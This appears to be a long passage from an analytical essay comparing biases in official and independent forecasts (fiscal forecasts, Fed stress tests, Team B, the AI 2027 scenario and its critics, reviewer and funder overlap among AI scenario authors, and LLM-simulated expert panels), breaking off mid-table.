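The ministry's estimates have a bias of half a percentage point and miss by 0.5 points on average. The institute's estimates have no bias, because their errors cancel out, but they miss by 1.5 points on average. The institute is therefore less biased but much less accurate.

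The European Commission's *Forecast Tracker*, which covers EU countries' forecasts from 2000 onwards, gives both kinds of measure. (It subtracts the other way round, so optimism about growth appears there as a negative number.) One of its measures of accuracy is the root mean squared error, or RMSE: square each error, take the average, then take the square root. Large misses count for more. The two ideas are linked by a simple formula:

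RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

The ministry's mean squared error is 0.25, all from bias, while the institute's is 2.5, all from variance. Anyone who knew that the ministry's forecasts were always half a point too high could subtract half a point and get a perfect forecast. A government that used the forecasts uncorrected would plan to spend slightly too much every year, and its debt would build up.

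### Official forecasts in 33 countries

A government that forecasts a shrinking deficit has less reason to raise taxes or cut spending now. In 2001, for example, the White House predicted nearly $5 trillion of budget surpluses over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, tested whether such optimism was systematic in 33 countries, 26 of them European. These were the average errors, with positive numbers for optimism:

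| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Forecasts become less accurate further ahead, but without bias they would be too high about as often as too low. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking.

Optimism about growth explains much of the optimism about budgets. Frankel estimates that when growth falls one point short of the forecast, the budget balance falls short by about half a percent of GDP. The growth error would therefore account for the whole budget error at one year, but only about 0.9 of the 1.5 percentage points at three years. Some of the rest may come from spending that overruns the plan. Frankel adds that officials may know their forecasts tend to be optimistic and still publish an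 ambitious figure as a target, so a poor forecast doesn't necessarily mean they fooled themselves.

The averages probably exaggerate the role of politics. The data end in 2009, and for many European countries the three-year figures cover only 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis had a large effect on a short record. Outside forecasters might have missed the crisis too.

Frankel also found more optimism when the economy was far from its long-run trend in either direction. Someone who simply extended the recent past would instead be too hopeful in a boom and too gloomy in a slump. But his test combined booms and slumps into one measure of distance from the trend, so strong optimism in booms could produce much of the result by itself.

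Budget rules seem to have made forecasts worse. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Their budget forecasts for two years ahead were more optimistic than other countries' by about 0.9% of GDP, and the extra optimism came mainly in booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, until the crisis of 2010 most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast every year that they would soon be below it, which let them comply on paper without changing their policies.

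In the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic, but Frankel found no such bias in their budget forecasts. He suggests that their admission depended on the deficits they actually reported, so an overly optimistic budget forecast would have gained them little.

### Chile's outside panels

Chile is Frankel's main example of how to correct this bias. In 2000 it adopted a rule that allows a larger deficit only when the economy is below its long-run trend or the price of copper, its main export, is below normal. Two panels of outside experts decide what the trend and the normal price are, so the government can't call a boom normal and spend the proceeds. Chile saved most of its copper revenue when prices rose between 2003 and 2008, then spent heavily in the recession of 2009.

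Chile's forecasts were pessimistic on average. The budget balance turned out better than the one-year forecast by 1.4% of GDP, and growth was 0.8 points higher than forecast. Frankel credits the panels, but the budget average covers 1977 to 2009 and the panels existed for only the last third of that period, so the average can't show what changed in 2000. The panels also judge long-run trends and do not write the yearly forecast. In the published abstract, Frankel says more cautiously that Chile's institutions "may have solved the problem".

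An error of 1.4% of GDP is also a large bias, seven times the average country's error at the same horizon, but it is in the cautious direction. Whether that is a success depends on the forecast's purpose, since a treasury trying to limit debt may welcome it while a ministry that needs money for schools may not. Frankel mentions that Canada, too, overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. A finance ministry can benefit from pessimistic forecasts, much as the ministry that rehearses only the crises it would fail can benefit from pessimistic scenarios.

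### Finance ministries and independent institutes

The best-known case for outside forecasts is *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (Jonung and Larch, 2004), by two economists at the European Commission. It examines one-year growth forecasts by finance ministries in four large countries and by the institutes that supply the official forecast in three smaller ones. The records start in 1987, or in some cases 1994, and run to about 2003.

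| Country | Forecaster | Average error (positive = optimistic) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Finance ministry | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| France | Finance ministry | 0.42 | 1.45 |
| Italy | Finance ministry | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| United Kingdom | Treasury | −0.04 | 1.29 |
| Belgium | Federal Planning Bureau | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| Netherlands | Central Planning Bureau | −0.18 | 1.41 |
| Austria | Institute of Economic Research | −0.10 | 1.24 |

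The four ministries had an average bias of 0.44 points, and the three institutes had almost none. The difference in accuracy is much less clear. Italy's ministry had the largest bias in the table but a slightly smaller RMSE than the Dutch bureau. Even in Germany, bias accounts for only about a tenth of the mean squared error. Most of the misses came from events the forecasters did not foresee, and independence would not have helped with those.

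The British Treasury's own forecasts of growth one year ahead showed no bias, although it published them earlier in the year than the other forecasters and so had less information. An insider can therefore produce an unbiased forecast. But Frankel found that British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, so a reader who had checked only the one-year growth forecasts would have trusted the longer ones too much.

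Jonung and Larch describe the three institutes' forecasts as having no statistically significant bias, but the data cover too few years for the test to have much chance of detecting one. Belgium's errors vary so much that the standard error is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, depending on the number of years, so the true bias could be zero or as large as France's 0.42. By the same rough calculation, France's bias is also hard to distinguish from zero, although Jonung and Larch mark it as significant.

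The institutes were legally separate from the government but received most of their funds from it. If their forecasts were unbiased, organisational independence may have been enough, even without full financial independence.

Jonung and Larch wanted the law to require finance ministries to use an outside body's forecast. They suggested, among others, the European Commission, their own employer, which they said had a good record. In *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, a set of slides about their work, Martin (2013) thought they had overstated the Commission's advantage except in Germany, where the official forecast was too optimistic by 0.95 points on average and the Commission's by 0.24. Martin was persuaded that official forecasts are biased, but asked why the paper covered only four countries when an earlier study had covered 15.

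### Do better-run countries choose independent forecasters?

Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria differ from Germany, France and Italy in many ways besides who writes the forecast. A country with careful officials and little political pressure on its statistics might be more willing to set up an outside institute, and its ministry might have forecast well without one. Neither Frankel's comparison of Chile with other countries nor the table of seven forecasters rules out this possibility.

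Austria shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Its fiscal council evaluated forecasts from 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias in either the outside institute's or the finance ministry's, according to a document the Council of the European Union published in December 2025. The institute's involvement may have kept the ministry from biasing its forecasts, or the ministry may have been unbiased anyway.

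Comparisons within one country, several of which Frankel cites, avoid the problem because both forecasters face the same economy and political system. Japan's official growth forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were too optimistic by 0.7 points and significantly less accurate than private ones. In the United States, the White House budget office was less accurate on growth, inflation and unemployment than the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress. These results favour outsiders, but they don't show that the same people would have forecast differently if they had worked elsewhere, since an outside body may also have better staff or publish later, when more is known.

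Researchers can also follow countries before and after they set up a fiscal council, a public body that writes or checks the government's forecasts. Casey's (2026) presentation *Independent Fiscal Institutions* describes the need for "independent 'referees' for fiscal rules and forecasts". Because countries created their councils in different years, researchers can compare a country that has just set one up with others that have not yet.

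Suppose the typical error in one country's growth forecasts falls from 2 points to 1.2 after it creates a council, while the error in a similar country without a council falls from 2 to 1.7 over the same years. Something else, perhaps a calmer economy, improved forecasts in both countries, so only the additional fall of 0.5 points counts as the effect of the council. Permanent differences between the two countries don't affect this estimate, because the method compares each country with its own past.

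Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, studied 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. After a country created a fiscal council, its government's forecasts of growth, revenue and spending became more accurate. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. Metz and colleagues think governments gradually changed their behaviour because somebody was checking their forecasts and their reputation was at stake.

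This is the best evidence against the idea that good forecasters choose to have councils, but it isn't conclusive, because countries may create a council just when they are ready to improve. After a debt crisis, a new government might set up a council, replace the head of the budget office and buy better data in the same year. Forecast errors also tend to shrink after a crisis because they were unusually large during it. Budget forecasts improved slowly, which fits the reputation explanation better than it fits a quick recovery from a crisis, although other reforms can be slow too.

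Metz and colleagues studied whether the government's forecasts improved when a council existed. In many countries the council only checks those forecasts, so the study supports outside scrutiny more directly than outside authorship. Its main result is about the size of errors, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from less optimism.

Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, prefer that an outside body write the forecast. Euro countries must have an independent institution either produce or endorse their growth forecast, and only a few have it produce the forecast. Beetsma and colleagues argue that a council is reluctant to reject a whole budget, so a government that writes its own forecast can bias it as much as it expects the council to tolerate. They also found that budgets turned out better relative to plan where a council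 with a lot of media attention wrote or assessed the growth forecast, so a council with little attention may have little effect.

The same researchers give a reason to doubt how large the problem is. In one-year budget forecasts from 27 EU countries, covering 1999 until just before the pandemic, the average error across countries was close to zero. But Greece's forecasts were too optimistic by about 2% of GDP, and Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by 1.75%. Errors from different countries can cancel, as the institute's yearly errors did in the example. Governments also made more ambitious plans for years further ahead, and often fell short of them. This fits fairly well with Frankel's finding of only a small average bias at one year and a much larger one at three.

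### When outsiders depend on insiders

An outside forecaster may need information that only the government has, such as how much a planned tax will raise. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared deficit forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and national governments for 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007. The international bodies' forecasts had some of the same problems as the governments' forecasts. Merola and Pérez suggest that staff at the international bodies, short of information, relied on the governments' forecasts for inside knowledge and picked up some of their political bias.

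If so, an outsider with an independent employer and budget could still reproduce the insider's bias. Access to the underlying data would remedy this, because the outsider wouldn't have to guess how much of a ministry's estimate reflects hope rather than knowledge. For a similar reason, METR had to ask Anthropic for unredacted drafts and other private evidence.

Politicians can also use the rules an outside body must follow to influence its forecasts. Frankel describes how American legislators gave tax cuts an expiry date while saying openly that they meant to extend them. The CBO had to forecast the law as written, so it reported only a limited loss of revenue. The politicians had chosen the assumption behind that forecast, even though the CBO's staff did not share their optimism.

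Outsiders can be biased too. *Even professional economists can't escape political bias* (Lakdawala, 2025) describes a study of nearly 40 years of forecasts by economists at banks, consulting firms and universities, none of whom had to defend a government budget. Those who leaned Republican predicted stronger growth under Republican presidents than those who leaned Democratic, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

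### Bank stress tests

In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, writes a scenario about a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. Many banks also run the Fed's scenario through their own models and publish the results.

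The banks usually expect smaller loan losses than the Fed does. In 2026, this was true of all 20 banks that published their results, according to *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*, an analysis on the trade site Risk.net. JP Morgan, which had the largest gap, projected losses of $70.2 billion. In an earlier year, the eight largest banks together projected loan losses of $161.3 billion, 34% below the Fed's figure, compared with 28% the year before (*US banks underestimate loan losses in Fed stress test*).

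If each of the 20 banks' estimates had been equally likely to fall above or below the Fed's, all 20 would fall below it about once in a million times. The banks use similar data and methods, so their estimates are not independent, but chance is still a poor explanation. Self-interest may be the reason, although the Fed's estimate sets the capital requirement, so a bank gains less from a low estimate of its own than it might seem. A bank could still want to reassure investors, or believe its loans are safer than other banks' loans.

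In another year, the largest banks estimated their loan losses at 18% below the Fed's figure but their trading losses above it (*US banks lowball loan pain, overstate trading hit in Fed tests*). A general wish to look safe doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered both estimates.

These figures also cannot show who is biased, because the recession in the scenario did not happen. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* describes its projections as "hypothetical estimates". The banks may be too hopeful, or the Fed may be too cautious because it would be blamed if a bank passed and then failed. The banks know more about individual borrowers, while the Fed can compare the same kind of loan at 32 banks.

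None of these gaps measures the effect of who wrote the scenario, because the banks and the Fed used the same one. To study authorship, a bank would have to write a recession of its own. Suppose the results for one bank were as follows:

| Scenario | Model | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's | The Fed's | $10 billion |
| The Fed's | The bank's | $8 billion |
| The bank's | The bank's | $5 billion |

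The bank's complete exercise produces an estimated loss $5 billion smaller than the Fed's. The model accounts for $2 billion of the difference and the scenario for $3 billion. A newspaper that compared only the top and bottom rows would attribute the whole difference to either the bank's model or its scenario.

Even the $3 billion would not prove that the bank had softened its scenario. A bank that lends mainly to farmers might reasonably write about a drought, while the Fed's single recession has to suit every bank. The drought could be much more dangerous to that bank than the recession, or it could be a convenient way to avoid testing for a fall in house prices. A reviewer would need to run both scenarios through the same model, then ask why the bank chose the drought.

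### Should the tested banks comment on the test?

Since 2025, the Fed has been moving towards letting the public comment on its stress-test scenarios and models. Global Finance, a trade magazine, described 2026 as a transition to a test meant to be more transparent and less volatile. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on 24 June that the year's results, with more than $708 billion of hypothetical losses, would not change large banks' capital requirements. These will stay in place until 2027, when the Fed will use models that take public feedback into account. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that feedback would "instill greater confidence in the stress test and its results".

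There is a good case for openness. The Fed's single scenario and set of models affect how much every large bank can lend, so a mistake in them is expensive. Academics and rival banks may notice errors that the Fed's staff have missed. An open process also lets readers see who asked for a change, which was difficult to see when the nuclear industry objected to the size of a vehicle bomb.

The main objection is that banks could learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Suppose the Fed's model assumes a 5% loss on all loans in some category, although the safest would lose 3% and the riskiest 10%. A bank that knows this can move $20 billion from the safest to the riskiest loans and charge higher interest. Its true expected loss in the recession rises by $1.4 billion, but its loss in the test stays the same.

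The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calls these concerns about "gaming" misplaced or significantly overstated. It argues that the Fed can keep changing the test while accepting comments on it. The group has an obvious interest, but its argument is reasonable up to a point. The 2026 test started from the banks' positions at the end of 2025, so a bank that saw a new scenario after that date could not rearrange its loans for it. A published model is easier to exploit than a new scenario, because the bank has time to adjust and the Fed may use the model again.

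Comments on different subjects also deserve different treatment. If a bank says the model overstates losses on car loans, the Fed can check the claim against car loan losses in past recessions. If the bank says a 10% unemployment rate is too severe, past data help much less, because the test is supposed to be worse than what people expect. The Fed could accept corrections of the first kind and keep the choice of severity for itself. If comments influenced severity too, the banks with the most to gain would probably send the most, and few people who would suffer from a bank failure would write in.

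### What carries over to AI exercises

Finance ministries and outside institutes forecast the same quantities in the same units and learn within a year or so how wrong they were. Most AI scenarios lack shared quantities, common units and prompt feedback, partly because their authors seldom give probabilities. Even with yearly forecasts, bias takes a long time to detect. If growth errors typically vary by 1.4 percentage points, a forecaster would need about 30 years of results to clearly distinguish an average error of half a point from chance. A developer that runs a few exercises a year and changes the scenario each time can't learn from its record in the same way.

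The forecasters also could not choose their subject. A finance minister can make a deficit look small but has to publish some number for it, whereas someone writing an AI scenario can leave out model theft. The budget studies are therefore some evidence of how insiders judge a danger once it is on the list, but not of which dangers they would put there.

Some of the findings still seem likely to apply to AI, because they concern forecasters' incentives rather than economics. The bias grew where uncertainty was greater, and an AI scenario set in 2030 is at least as uncertain as a three-year budget plan. Euro countries were more optimistic when a limit applied to them and they could meet it with a forecast. A developer that must show its risk is below a threshold is in a similar position if its evidence is its own written assessment. The experience of countries waiting to join the euro suggests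 that it helps to judge results instead of forecasts, for instance by running an unannounced drill.

Drills would also allow a direct comparison. Before each one, the developer's staff and an outside team could separately predict how long the company will take to detect a theft, revoke access and warn customers. The outside team would need the same technical information as the staff and would have to make its predictions before seeing theirs. If the staff predict 30 minutes for detection and it takes 50, they were 20 minutes too optimistic. After a few dozen predictions across several companies, researchers could compare the average signed error of each group.

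## What biases do independent authors bring?

Outside authors don't have to pass the exercise they write, but they still have opinions, colleagues, funders and gaps in their knowledge. Whoever chooses them also has some control over their conclusions. In 1976 the US government had Soviet strength and aims reassessed by outsiders, who exaggerated the threat.

### Team B

Critics of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), including members of a presidential advisory board, thought its analysts underestimated the Soviet military. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let panels of outsiders review the same secret evidence. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

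Team B was independent of the analysts it criticised, but according to the panel's own report, the organisers deliberately picked people known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held. Selection like this can skew a result even if every author is honest. Suppose 100 experts estimate the size of a bomber fleet, and their answers are spread evenly between 100 and 400, with an average of 250. A sponsor who picks the ten experts with the highest estimates gets an average of about 385.

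The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, reasoning by which a lack of evidence could never count against the threat.

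The insiders were also biased. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that it, too, had overestimated how fast Soviet forces were modernising. Team B was therefore pushing the agency towards an error it already tended to make. Its criticism of the agency's methods was more reasonable, since a count of missiles does not show what a government intends to do with them. But the sponsors learned little from Team B's report of a severe threat, because they had picked authors who already expected one.

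### Who wrote AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario by independent authors. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By April 2027 OpenBrain has an AI system that programs better than any person, and the story then splits into two endings, one more hopeful than the other.

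AI Futures Project describes its team in *About Us*. Daniel Kokotajlo previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen founded an organisation that campaigns for AI safety, Eli Lifland has an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and Romeo Dean specialises in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. Jonas Vollmer, who ran operations and gave feedback, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation.

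None of the authors would have to respond to the crisis as an AI company, but some had strong views about how such a company would behave. According to his profile on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly around the time of AGI. This history gives him knowledge that most outsiders lack, but also a reason to expect the worst of AI companies.

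Details in the scenario's footnotes fit that expectation. In the AI Futures Project's account, OpenBrain has a capable security team but mostly blocks it from taking steps that would slow research. The company also treats the danger of its systems as a reason not to inform the public. Of the 200 staff it isolates to work on its most secret project, 140 work on making AI more capable and only ten on alignment. A developer writing about itself would probably have left these details out. They may well be accurate, but they are the judgement of people who already distrusted AI companies.

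### How the authors wrote it

According to the introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the authors wrote until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, without aiming for any particular ending. They then wrote the more hopeful branch, which they found harder because this time they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The first ending is therefore closer to a forecast, while the second shows what the authors thought it would take to avoid the first.

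AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Some of the responding parties took part in the exercises, as past players include congressional staff and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the published version of the exercise starts from the scenario's own account of April 2027, when an AI system outperforms human programmers and China has already stolen a model. Most games end with superintelligence. This agrees with the scenario but supports it only weakly, because the players begin after the steps that a sceptic would be most likely to dispute.

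The named reviewers include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, so the authors consulted at least one person who did not share their views. They also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Few AI developers pay strangers to find fault with their scenarios. However, the authors still decide which objections count, and corrections are unlikely to satisfy a reader who rejects the whole premise.

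Many readers took the title as the authors' best guess, which it was not quite. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario is close to their *mode*, the single most likely course, and that their *median* date for AGI was somewhat later. An invented forecast shows the difference:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
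| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 while thinking there was an 80% chance that the date was wrong. The authors disclosed this in a footnote, which many readers would have missed.

### Criticism and the authors' own grades

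Two months after publication, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the forecasts behind the date, mainly the forecast of AI's "time horizon". The time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If each doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. The authors gave substantial weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

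The difference matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Number of doublings | Time at a steady pace | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 30 | 180 months | 57 months |
| Any number | No limit | Less than 60 months |

The last row comes from summing the series, 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. An author who assumes this kind of growth is therefore also assuming that AI will be able to do tasks of any length within five years, almost regardless of how good it is today. The assumption could be right, but it needs good evidence because it largely determines the forecast.

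Lifland released an improved model on 8 June 2025, but titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that most of the objections still applied. Others took intermediate positions. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism but defends the use of flawed models. Its author had already set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

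One of the scenario's authors replied that the model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it had allowed people like titotal to find its faults. The second point is persuasive. Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared, and *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* praises the team for being open to criticism. The first point is weaker, because the least bad model may still be too poor to plan around. A ministry could still use the scenario to ask what it would do if AI progress were very fast, even if it doesn't believe the date.

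The authors have since graded the scenario against events. They first judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later thought it was "more like 75%". In the scenario, AI outperforms human programmers about 24 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen after 37 months, around May 2028, and at 75%, after 32 months, around December 2027.

These grades suggest that the scenario was too fast, but not wildly so. However, the authors did the grading themselves, and they chose which claims to grade and how to combine the grades. A single figure for speed also can't show whether they were right about things that either happen or don't, such as the theft of a model or a government's reaction to it. An outside grader could check the figure with little effort by using the same list of claims.

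### When the author of a policy writes its test

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also proposed a use for scenarios written by people who are clearly not independent. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose an AI policy to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

The proposal lists several flaws this could expose. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may find they have no idea what that would involve. Someone who wants to "beat China" has to say what the winner would do next. A supporter of stricter liability for AI developers may notice that a court case would come too late to affect a race between two companies two months apart.

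The team reports that while writing one scenario, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It then added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities too. Authors can evidently find some of their own mistakes by repeatedly asking what happens next.

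The method is much better at finding contradictions than at finding dangers the author would rather not think about. The policy's author chooses the world used to test it, and can keep adjusting that world until the policy works. Suppose half of all proposals are good and every good one passes. If 60% of bad proposals also pass when authors write their own tests, a proposal that passes has a 62.5% chance of being good. If only 20% of bad proposals pass when critics write the tests, that chance rises to 83%.

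The team anticipates part of this problem. It treats a successful scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint in a bid for a building contract, and wants outside reviewers to look for remaining confusions. It also suggests asking how far the author had to twist the most likely future to make a policy matter. It warns that people find an event more likely after imagining it in detail, so authors may come to believe their own scenarios.

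One of the team's tests is whether the world in the scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. A reader of the proposal commented that governments led by impulsive people do not behave like this, citing tariffs and inconsistent export controls. If the policy's author and the reviewers all assume rational governments, none of them will test the policy against an irrational one.

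Larsen has since led the writing of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a scenario illustrating its recommendation to US policymakers. The team had insisted that *AI 2027* did not mix prediction with recommendation. The newer scenario openly mixes them, so a reader who trusted the first because it was not promoting a policy should read the second more sceptically. A fairer test would let a critic choose the starting conditions. The team mentions Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who has explored using scenarios to attack AI legislation.

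### Different organisations, the same reviewers

Agreement among independent authors is more convincing if they reached their conclusions separately. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) kept people with direct industry affiliations out of its expert group, but it drew many of its experts from organisations that write AI scenarios or forecasts. CFG lists Kokotajlo and Lifland, three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), and one each from RAND, the AI research organisation Forethought, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The three from CIGI include Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian scenarios. CFG also thanks Dexter Docherty and Hamish Hobbs, who co-wrote the OECD's scenarios.

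Some scenario authors review one another's work. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote CFG's scenario set, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), also reviewed AI 2027. Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis reviewed both. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, reviewed AI 2027 and publicly recommended it. He founded Mila, which helped develop the FlowGPT exercises, and he helped write the EU's Code of Practice. CFG also took part in an informal study group where researchers from several organisations met regularly to criticise one another's scenarios.

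Nothing here suggests improper influence. Few people know enough about advanced AI to review such work, so it makes sense for them to consult one another. The exclusion of industry was also limited, since it did not rule out Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. That probably helped CFG, because he knew things about AI companies that an outsider would not.

The cost is that the reviewers may share their mistakes. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* people make estimates that are equally good, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, together they are worth

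*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2, 18 reviewers are worth about four independent ones. Raising the number to 100 adds less than one more. With a correlation of 0.5, neither group is worth more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation among these reviewers, and the formula applies to numerical estimates rather than to spotting missing dangers, but the same thing happens with omissions. A hundred people who have read the same essays can all overlook something that a trade unionist or a bank regulator would notice in the first hour.

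An error in one set of scenarios could spread to another through a shared number. CFG estimated how much computing power developers would use to train their largest models in each of its scenarios. Its usual upper limit was AI 2027's estimate of how much the best-equipped American company could obtain. CFG also compared its own growth assumptions, which start at 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, with AI 2027's figure of 3.4. If AI 2027 overestimated the supply of chips, CFG's limit is too high as well. CFG partly guarded against this by using a second limit from Epoch AI and by letting growth slow over time, most sharply in its plateau scenario.

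### Shared funders

The organisations' funders overlap too, though less neatly. The table's funding information comes from the organisations themselves, including the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Centre for Future Generations (*Our funding*), and from a fundraising appeal, *Forethought has room for more funding*.

| Organisation | Connection to the scenarios | Funders or backers it names |
|---|---|---|
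| AI Futures Project | Wrote AI 2027; two members reviewed CFG's set | Survival and Flourishing Fund; a major individual donor; smaller gifts |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Kokotajlo once worked there; Vollmer co-founded it | Coefficient Giving; Survival and Flourishing Fund; Macroscopic Ventures; others |
| Forethought | One member reviewed CFG's set | Longview and Coefficient Giving recommend it to donors |
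| RAND's AGI games | A RAND researcher reviewed CFG's set | Coefficient Giving; Longview; others |
| CFG | Wrote its own set; one author reviewed AI 2027 | Dreamery Foundation and Tanka Foundation (seed funding) |

Coefficient Giving supports or recommends three of the five. As with RAND's games, donors can affect which scenarios get written without editing any of them. Someone who expects AI to stay an ordinary technology may find it harder to get a grant for a scenario. If so, published scenarios would lean towards dramatic futures even if every author wrote freely.

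CFG's seed money came from elsewhere and covers its basic costs for five years. CFG also refuses to take its main funding from governments or companies. Few scenario authors are more financially independent, yet its reviewers still came from the same circle. More money from different sources would not have made CFG's experts think differently. For different views, CFG would have had to look for people outside the field, who might have needed much more time to understand the subject.

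### An author with something to sell

Citrini Research, a firm that sells research to investors, published a scenario in February 2026 in which AI causes an economic crisis. The firm would not have to respond to such a crisis as a central bank or an AI developer would, so it counts as an outsider. But its customers buy and sell shares, and a scenario that frightens enough of them can move prices whether or not the crisis happens.

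An author who has bet $10 million that the shares of some software companies will fall could publish a vivid story about their collapse. If the shares then drop by 3%, the author gains $300,000 and, by closing the bet the next day, keeps it however the scenario is later judged. This example is invented and is not a claim about what Citrini owned. A research firm can also benefit without any bet, because a dramatic story attracts attention and brings in subscribers in a way that an uneventful one does not.

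A fund that owns shares in AI companies gains when people expect rapid progress, even if the scenario that convinces them also contains a catastrophe. Vollmer's role at an AI venture fund might pull him towards predicting rapid progress, while the team's calls for caution pull the other way, so it is hard to predict how his interest would skew a scenario, if at all. The AI Futures Project disclosed the connection on its website. Authors who write about companies they could trade in could also disclose their financial positions before they publish.

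### Do outsiders know too little?

People outside AI companies may also be wrong because they see new systems late. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. If so, authors who relied on the median expert forecast would write scenarios in which AI advances too slowly, and a ministry that used them would have less time to prepare than it expected.

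AI 2027 erred in the opposite direction. Its authors also worked outside the companies, but they wrote a scenario that they themselves considered too fast. Outsiders therefore have no common bias that a reader could subtract, as a reader could with a ministry whose growth forecasts are always half a point too high. The two groups also produced different things, since the experts gave their best estimates, while AI 2027 was a single story that its authors expected to run ahead of actual events.

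The experts may have been wrong because they lacked information, but they may also have been cautious about predicting any dramatic change, or have paid more attention to AI's failures than to its test scores. A median for the whole panel can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to score people who work at AI developers separately from everyone else on the same questions. If the employees did better only on questions about unreleased systems, inside information would be the likely reason. If they did better on everything, they might just expect faster progress in general, which would make their forecasts more accurate in a period of fast progress.

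Even a clear win for employees would not settle who should write the scenarios, because the employees, like the finance ministries, would have answered questions someone else chose.

### A panel of experts inside one model

Language models seem to offer a way to avoid human authors' biases, since they have no career or budget to protect, and they can write a scenario in minutes. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to play entire panels of people and write scenarios about Germany's energy transition up to 2050. One of the two authors works at Google. They present the work, which is not peer-reviewed, as a proof of concept.

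The model first played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They agreed on 15 factors, such as how strict climate policy is and how much of it the public accepts, and gave each factor three possible states, which allows 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. The model then scored how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. It gave 1,890 separate scores, nine for each of the 210 ordered pairs of factors.

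A method called cross-impact balance uses these scores to find combinations that fit together. For each factor, it adds up the influence of all the others on each possible state. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total. In a simplified example with invented scores, two factors affect the price of carbon:

| | High carbon price | Low carbon price |
|---|---|---|
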